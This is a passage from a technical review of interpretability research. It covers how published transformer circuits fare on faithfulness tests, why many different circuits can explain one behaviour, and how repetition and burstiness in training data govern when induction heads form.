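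### How known circuits fare

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four came from trained models: the induction circuit in a small transformer, a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and a circuit in the same model that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

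The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outscores the full model on about as many examples as the full model outscores the circuit, within a tolerance. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains still vary with the full model's scores. If they do, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. The minimality test adds a random path, assumed to be useless, to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of that path's edges. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no clearly larger effect than removing the random path's edge.

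| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The induction circuit did best among the circuits from trained models, although it came from a toy model, where the tests are easier to pass. Its performance still differed detectably from the full model's. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

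The indirect-object circuit met the minimality criterion in the original study but failed the new test. The original criterion lets the researcher remove other heads first, while the new test removes single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, so a circuit with redundant edges can fail it. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of this circuit's edges together, and about 50% of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

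The published circuits still did better than random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Ablating any of the four also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But damage from ablation is unreliable evidence on its own. With resample ablation, removing the indirect-object or later-year circuit reduced performance more than removing the entire model did, but this effect disappeared with zero ablation.

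### The ablation is part of the claim

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that researchers must make to compute any faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to insert, which token positions to change, which direction to patch in, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

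They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific positions. Resample ablation of heads gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position. Ablating connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when done at specific positions. Some other combinations gave scores below zero. The median over 100% is damaging because it comes from the version that best matches the original researchers' hypothesis, which described the circuit as a set of connections at specific positions.

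The result also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 1.0, and the circuit's are 2.0 on both. Averaging first gives 2.0 out of 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the real data. They also found prompts where the circuit's percentage reached the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while being far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others.

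The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. One compiled transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses its direct connection to the input only for each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes them, so it seems essential. In earlier work, three automated search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues made them work on connections and compared their results with the circuit that is correct for resample ablation.

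I would not read this as a reason to pick one ablation and ignore the rest.

 

The type of ablation determines what is being tested. Zero ablation tests the indirect-object circuit for everything the model needs, including the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so it tests only the choice between names. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation. For a stricter test than trying a few inserted values, Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the model for every value that the ablated parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. So far they have done this only for vision models.

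### Other inputs and other tasks

A circuit that is faithful on one set of inputs may not be faithful on others that seem to pose the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Both circuits remained faithful on the other's inputs in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and names the object in a given box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for completing repeated sequences, the task closest to induction, were the exception and transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

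High faithfulness also doesn't show that the inputs share one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mix of addition problems and the box task, and found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had largely merged two mechanisms.

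Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two further properties on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if it matters more for its own task than the circuits of other tasks do. They found circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component without patching them one by one. For each example they kept the top 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of 1,000 examples.

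Removing a tenth of a model may do damage whatever the removed parts were doing. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set of other components of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If an intact model is always right, and its accuracy is 90% after ablating the random set and 34% after ablating the circuit, the necessity is 0.56. Specificity is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. These tests were run once with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and once with individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

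| Measure (EAP-IG / RelP) | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on a science quiz about as much as ablating the quiz's own circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave the same pattern. The two search methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components found in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

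Specificity is probably low partly because the circuits share large components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks, and its addition circuit contains about 24 of them, so too few remain to build a random control from the same type of component. The circuit's necessity score may partly reflect the loss of nearly all the model's feed-forward blocks.

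For the induction circuit, these results mean that a drop in performance after ablation is weak evidence without a control. In the experiment that removed induction heads from Qwen2.5 models, the control was to remove the same number of other heads, which had little effect. The experiment didn't test whether removing the induction heads would reduce performance on unrelated tasks by a similar amount.

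### Needed now and needed during training

The tests so far all use a fully trained model. If ablating a circuit destroys an ability, the trained model depends on that circuit, but this doesn't show that the model gained the ability because the circuit formed.

A model might first learn to continue repeated text with heads that copy any plausible earlier token, and later come to rely on an induction circuit instead. Ablating the induction circuit after training would remove the ability, even though the model had the ability before the circuit formed. Conversely, a head might help another head to form and then lose its own function. Ablating it after training would have no effect, although training would have gone differently without it. If something had prevented a circuit from forming, training might have built another one that did the same job.

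Ablation showed that backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when the Name Mover heads are removed, but it couldn't show why training produced the backup heads. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. Testing this would require training similar models with and without dropout, which they didn't do.

Ablating the same circuit at successive checkpoints can show when the model starts to depend on it, provided the model can already do the task. Li and Subramani found necessity hard to interpret during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B because accuracy was close to chance for most of it. Even a clear result at every checkpoint would not show whether the ability would have appeared without the circuit. Testing this requires changing the training and running it again.

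## Whether behaviour picks out a single circuit

Papers refer to "the induction circuit" and "the indirect-object circuit" as if only one circuit could pass a given test, such as faithfulness, for a given behaviour and set of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption to identifiability in statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can single out one setting of its parameters.

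A behaviour may not pick out a single circuit, either because several sets of components pass the same test or because one set allows several accounts of what it computes. Either problem limits what researchers can conclude about training. If many circuits fit a behaviour, showing that some data produced the behaviour doesn't show which circuit the data produced.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

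Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only 18 connections, so they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A description was valid only if the neuron's activations fell into separate ranges for the gate's 0s and 1s. The 85 circuits had about 536 valid descriptions each, or 45,543 in total. (The paper's overview diagram gives 25, but only the larger number fits the average.)

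The researchers also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Their test was the interchange intervention. They ran the network on one input, replaced the activations thought to carry an intermediate value with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
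- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| Inputs A, B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm whose intermediate values are "A or B" and "not (A and B)" doesn't keep track of which input was 1, because those values are the same for 0, 1 and 1, 0. An algorithm that uses "A and not B" and "B and not A" does distinguish those cases, but it treats 0, 0 and 1, 1 as the same. The two algorithms give conflicting accounts of what the network represents before it produces its answer, yet both passed the interchange test perfectly in the same network. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to assign the intermediate values to neurons.

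As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures are undercounts, because the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, so some circuits that pass the tests on it might fail on a richer task. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These counts prove that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being unique, but they can't be used to predict how many circuits to expect in a language model, where nobody can enumerate them.

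### Circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task with as few shared edges as possible. Their method gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss favours circuits that do the task with every other edge set to zero, that contain few edges, and whose removal breaks the task. Once the search has found a circuit $R$, the next run adds a penalty for using its edges again:

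$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. To compare two circuits, they divide the number of edges that appear in both by the number that appear in either, a ratio known as the Jaccard index.

One circuit found for the indirect-object task had 1,158 edges, and another had 1,289. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, the overlap between two accurate circuits ranged from 5% to 11%.

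Over 20 runs on the indirect-object task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The penalty explains little of this variation, since 20 runs without it, from different random starting points, had only 20 edges in common out of 6,560.

#### Is there a common core?

The 20 circuits have 11 edges in common, which is far more than chance, since 20 random circuits of about 930 edges would almost certainly have none. Chen and colleagues read the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core, but with those 11 edges alone the model got over 90% of the examples right. Three of them were enough for 86.7%. These three run from the input through the first feed-forward layer to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output.

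The head is number 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. It is one of the two heads in *Copy Suppression* that lower the logit of a token that has already appeared. That suggests how three edges can be enough. With its query and key inputs cut, the head can't weight some positions more than others, so it averages over all of them. The repeated name enters the average twice and the other name, which is the correct answer, enters once. If the head lowers each name's logit in proportion, the repeated name's logit falls further, which favours the correct name. In the intact model, the same head lowers the correct name's logit relative to the repeated one. So a circuit can get the right answer in isolation through a mechanism that differs from what its parts do in the whole model.

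When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using these three edges, it could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the task as researchers usually define it, with the names in either order. It could still find one for each order separately. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

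#### Two circuits or two mechanisms

Low overlap is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. Removing either circuit from the model left an accuracy of about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. But removing the smaller circuit leaves 93% of the larger one's edges in place, so if the larger circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept much of its ability. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with one circuit when the other is removed.

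Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation supports the same conclusion. Under an assumption of local linearity, the score that decides between the two names is a sum of contributions from individual edges. Choosing 10 contributions out of 40 already gives about 848 million possible sums, many of them nearly equal. The answer depends only on which name scores higher, so small differences between sums don't change it. They prove that accurate circuits with little overlap must therefore exist. The proof concerns the subsets of edges a search could find, and doesn't show that the model relies on each subset separately.

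If loose tests are part of the problem, stricter ones should leave fewer circuits, and one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons supports this. They ran a search method called Edge Pruning several times on the indirect-object task. When they scored the method only on the answer, its two most different circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required it to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the two most different circuits overlapped by 34%, which is still well short of a single circuit.

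### Do different circuits compute the same thing?

Circuits with different edges might still carry out one computation. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite answers, although they measured different things.

#### Changing the inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task close to induction. The model reads five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples per condition. The extraction method, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's output probabilities.

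The mean Jaccard overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across models. It was only slightly higher for circuits from the same band, by at most 0.032. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions.

To see whether the edges found for only one band did something special for it, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions. They measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

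$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}.$$

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own frequency band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Edges that looked specific to rare tokens therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

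The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it in every model above 70 million parameters. The common edges also included the familiar copying mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the common part.

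A null result like this could mean that the tests can't detect different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues checked by training small transformers on a task with two rules. The correct answer had to be copied from the prompt after one cue token and recalled from a memorised table after another, regardless of the prompt. In six models, ablation confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on feed-forward layers. Circuits found by the same extraction procedure had an overlap of 0.21 between the rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated extractions for one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, at least in a model built to have one.

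#### Changing the analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. He used only GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the prompts, taking all the options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the size rule.

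The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that dominate it. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the computation in early layers and the other in late layers. Circuit size accounted for much of the disagreement. When he compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers dominated. For random circuits of matched size, 38% of pairs differed, so the discovered circuits carry some information about where the computation takes place.

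Mahale also compared which examples each circuit got right. Pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Suppose each circuit is right on 90% of examples. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of examples, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. He concludes that they aren't interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Makou and colleagues.

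#### What the disagreement comes down to

| | Changing the inputs | Changing the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | copying after a repeated prefix | indirect object |
| Search method | ACDC, fixed settings for each model | six objectives, many settings |
| Overlap between circuits | means of 0.37 to 0.76 across bands | median of 0.04 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models | 0.51 to 0.95, depending on size |
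| Agreement on individual examples | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60%, with a kappa of 0.015 |

Makou and colleagues compared circuits that were already fairly similar. Two circuits of equal size share 54% of their edges if their Jaccard index is 0.37, but only about 8% if it is 0.04. Their circuits also did the task well, whereas many of Mahale's did not. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end was 51%, about the same as guessing between two names. If circuits that fail at the task disagree, that isn't evidence against the equivalence of circuits that do it well.

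That doesn't refute Mahale's result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy was high. It also weakens the opposing case. For circuits with accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, unrelated errors would produce agreement on about 79% to 92% of examples, almost exactly the range Makou and colleagues report. Their agreement figures therefore don't show that the circuits succeed and fail on the same examples.

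Their better evidence is the transfer between bands and an interchange test, in which they replaced the residual-stream vector at the final position with one from an example in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other example's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both examples came from the same band. This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common tokens. The interchange test doesn't compare the insides of two extracted circuits, because they ran it on the whole model.

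The two papers are compatible if circuits can share a central mechanism and still make different mistakes. Makou and colleagues' circuits contain the same copying heads and differ largely in the connections around them, which could decide the answer on difficult examples. Researchers could test this directly by measuring agreement, corrected for chance, between circuits that are all highly faithful under one type of ablation, and by exchanging intermediate values between those circuits. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

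### Heads that change during training

The components of a circuit can also change while the behaviour persists. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. At each sampled checkpoint, Xu gave the model sequences in which a random pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times what uniform attention would give.

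Induction heads appeared after about 6 billion tokens of training in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. In OLMoE they were already present at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Pythia went on to train on 300 billion tokens, OLMo on 3 trillion and OLMoE on 5 trillion. By the end, the overlap between the first set of induction heads and the final set was only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

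In OLMoE, the attention scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia, one of the two leading early heads dropped to the threshold, while a head that had shown no induction at first reached 113. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined later. The final sets contain only three or four heads, so adding or removing one changes the overlap a lot.

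The attention score doesn't show whether a head has stopped contributing. Xu ablated groups of the heads that had lost the pattern. Some had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains, and these no longer mattered for induction. Others had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token. These still mattered, because finding the earlier copy is one step of induction. Part of the apparent turnover is therefore heads changing roles within the circuit.

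*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that heads remained stable across a short shift in the training data. This is consistent with heads being replaced over hundreds of billions of tokens. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia training. According to Makou and colleagues, the 2024 study found that the algorithm remained stable while the components that carried it out fluctuated.

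A circuit's importance can also change late in training. Li and Subramani measured necessity across the checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B by comparing the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random components. For one circuit, necessity fell from 50–70% to 9–13% after the final training stage. The model may have moved the computation elsewhere or developed backups for it, or random removals may have become more harmful. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

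### A class of circuits instead of one

A circuit could be defined as a class of implementations that do the same thing. Makou and colleagues suggest that each run of ACDC samples from such a class. This definition would help explain why repeated searches return different edges and why induction survives a change of heads. It also fits the finding in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that several induction heads share influential training examples.

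The reply is only as good as its definition of "the same thing". From weakest to strictest, two circuits might count as equivalent if they have:

1. the same average accuracy on the task;
2. the same successes and failures on individual examples, beyond what chance would produce;
3. the same response when the inputs change, including inputs that should cause errors;
4. matching intermediate values, so that a value computed in one circuit can replace its counterpart in the other.

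Chen and colleagues establish equivalence only in the first sense. Makou and colleagues go further by testing circuits on new token frequencies. The two algorithms for exclusive-or agree on every possible input, so they meet the first three criteria but fail the fourth. The fourth criterion also distinguishes induction through a previous-token head from the position-based algorithm, because the two rely on different intermediate values.

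Which criterion to use depends on the claim. The first three criteria are enough to show that some kind of data causes models to learn induction, because any implementation of induction counts. To show that the data builds the two-head wiring, the intermediate values must match as well. A class of circuits has no fixed location in the model, so ablating particular heads tests only one member of the class, and the function may survive because another member remains.

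The alternative is to train models with fewer circuits to choose from. In November 2025, OpenAI presented transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each component connects to only a few others and the circuits are compact. With fewer connections, fewer subsets can produce the right answer by coincidence. But a compact circuit isn't guaranteed to be the only one, as the 85 circuits in a network of 18 connections show. A July 2026 study with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, still found that the choices made in extracting a circuit matter.

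## Which structure in the data a circuit responds to

An induction circuit improves predictions only on text that repeats itself. In general, a circuit can lower the loss only if the training data contain a regularity for it to exploit, and "structure in the data" means any such regularity. Several kinds matter for induction and for in-context learning more widely:

- Repeated pairs: once "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, the next "Marie" is likely to come before "Curie" again.
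- Burstiness: a word that is rare in the whole corpus may appear twenty times in one article.
- Skewed frequencies: a few items are very common and most are rare. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the item at rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$.
- Variation within a class: examples of the same thing differ, as different people's drawings of one letter do.
- Hierarchical latent structure: hidden variables at several levels, such as the topic of a document and the type of a sentence, jointly determine the words.

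These kinds overlap. A bursty text usually contains more repeated pairs, so an experiment that changes one kind often changes another.

A circuit also adds little if another part of the model already exploits the same regularity. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying from the context. On a test with 128 tokens, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the copying component still copied random sequences better.

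### Burstiness and rare classes

The best-known evidence on burstiness comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which used images of handwritten characters from many alphabets, each character with a fixed numerical label. A 12-layer transformer read eight images, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. The other sequences used characters drawn at random.

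Because the labels never changed, the model could memorise them or look them up in the context. The researchers tested each strategy separately. To test in-context learning, they took two characters the model had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, and showed four examples of each before the query. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters and left the query's character out of the context.

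Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. Having more characters makes each one rarer, but that doesn't fully explain the effect, because models with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures per character. Greater variation within a class made both kinds of learning harder, but it tended to favour in-context learning because it hampered memorisation more.

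In these experiments, every character was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then gave 12,800 characters a Zipfian frequency distribution. When the skew was steep, the models memorised the common characters and lost in-context learning. At a Zipf exponent of 1, they did well at both. With that exponent, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of the data, which leaves a long tail of characters too rare to memorise. Natural language also has an exponent of about 1, although the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

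Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of bursty data, never performed above chance on the in-context test. Bursty data therefore lead to in-context learning only in some architectures.

Chan and colleagues measured what the models could do but didn't look for induction heads. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduced the effects in a minimal attention-only network, which links the effects more closely to a known circuit. Burstiness also combines how often an item recurs with how often the same thing follows it when it recurs, and the two may matter separately.

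### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues measure the two separately. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also repeats an earlier pair. If $c(w)$ counts the occurrences of token $w$ in a sequence of length $n$, and $c(b)$ those of the pair $b$, then

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad r = \frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}.$$

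In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four tokens are repeats:

| Repeated token | Next token the first time | Next token this time | Does copying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | yes |
| B | C | E | no |
| E | F | F | yes |
| F | A | none, the sequence ends | no |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Copying gives the right answer for two of those four, so the reliability is 0.5. The product, 0.2, is the rate of repeated pairs.

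Two datasets with the same rate of repeated pairs can reward copying very differently. Suppose a model without induction gives B a probability of $q$ after a repeated A. With induction, it gives B the correct probability $r$ and scales the other tokens' probabilities to fit. The average saving in loss per token is

$$f\left[\,r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right].$$

With $q = 0.01$, copying lowers the loss by about 0.38 nats per token when the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.9. If the two values are swapped, it lowers the loss by only 0.13 nats, because copying is then wrong nine times out of ten and the model can put only a little probability on the copied token.

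### Changing repetition in natural text

Aoyama and colleagues first trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on web text. They varied the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens the model reads at once. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point when induction heads appeared.

With larger batches, the bend came after fewer updates, but the steepness of the score's subsequent rise did not change consistently. Larger contexts also made the bend come earlier, and they made the rise steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Over 95% of stretches of text this short contain no repeated pair.

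A larger context changes several things at once, including the amount of text per update and the number of repeated pairs. The researchers therefore fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected training text so that a set proportion of the stretches contained at least one repeated pair. A higher proportion led to a steeper rise and a higher final score but had no significant effect on when the rise began. At 30%, no induction heads formed. In these runs, repetition affected whether the heads formed and how strong they became, and the amount of text per update affected when they appeared.

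Only repetition within a context gives a model something to copy. Training on the same documents many times does not, and it can do harm. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads.

### The boundary in generated text

Choosing natural passages gives only rough control over the frequency and reliability of repeats, so Aoyama and colleagues generated text with chosen values of both. They counted how often each token follows another in web text and sampled new sequences from those counts. No token repeated in the first half of a sequence, and the sampler produced repeats at the chosen rates in the second half. They trained 60 models, each on a different combination of frequency and reliability.

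Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values reversed, although the rate of repeated pairs is the same. A fitted curve separates the combinations that produced induction heads from those that didn't:

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}.$$

On this curve, the predicted best prefix-matching score is 0.5. The required reliability is 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01, 0.37 when it is 0.1, and 0.20 when it is 0.5.

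The curve fails as a threshold for real corpora. In 64-token stretches of the web text the researchers used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The curve requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on this text with 64-token contexts do acquire induction heads. Part of the gap arises because the frequencies on the curve apply only to the second half of each generated sequence, but correcting for this lowers the requirement only to about 0.23.

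A more likely explanation is that a few reliable word pairs could be enough to favor induction, even in text with low average reliability. The sampler gave every token the same chance of repeating its earlier continuation. Real text mixes words like "the", which can precede almost anything, with words that nearly always have the same successor. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, give the example of "Avada", which is often followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter. They argue that text sampled purely from word-pair probabilities often lacks consistent repeats and so doesn't produce induction heads. In their own training data, they add trigger tokens that always have the same successor within a sequence.

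The diversity of the training data can also affect which circuit a model learns. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) points out that if the repeated tokens come from a small fixed set, a model can memorise the set and match only those tokens. Its circuit would then pass a test on familiar tokens without being a general mechanism. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work by Kawata and colleagues in which low diversity favoured a shortcut based on position.

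#### Categories and word frequencies

In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the table from real text with artificial ones. They varied whether a token affects the next one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and whether overall token frequencies are uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian.

| Frequency, reliability | Tables in which a token affects the next |
|---|---|
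| 0.1, 0.1 | none produced induction heads |
| 0.1, 0.3 | only the Zipfian table with categories did |
| 0.9, 0.9 | all six did |

Categories and skewed frequencies therefore mattered only near the boundary. The evidence comes from one combination of frequency and reliability, but logit attribution and recall identify the same table for that combination.

The measures give conflicting results for tables in which tokens don't affect their successors. No head reached a high prefix-matching score on such data, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, but logit attribution and recall were high. The sampler had introduced a dependence into this data by forcing pairs to repeat. The researchers suggest that these models may copy successfully through another mechanism, without the usual attention pattern.

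### Predicting when induction heads appear

For data with enough repetition, Aoyama and colleagues found a simple law for the number of updates $U$ before induction heads start to form. With batch size $B$ and context size $C$,

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024,

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800.$$

Each update uses $16 \times 1{,}024 = 16{,}384$ tokens, so the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many tokens.

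The researchers trained six configurations with three random seeds each, which allows a direct comparison:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

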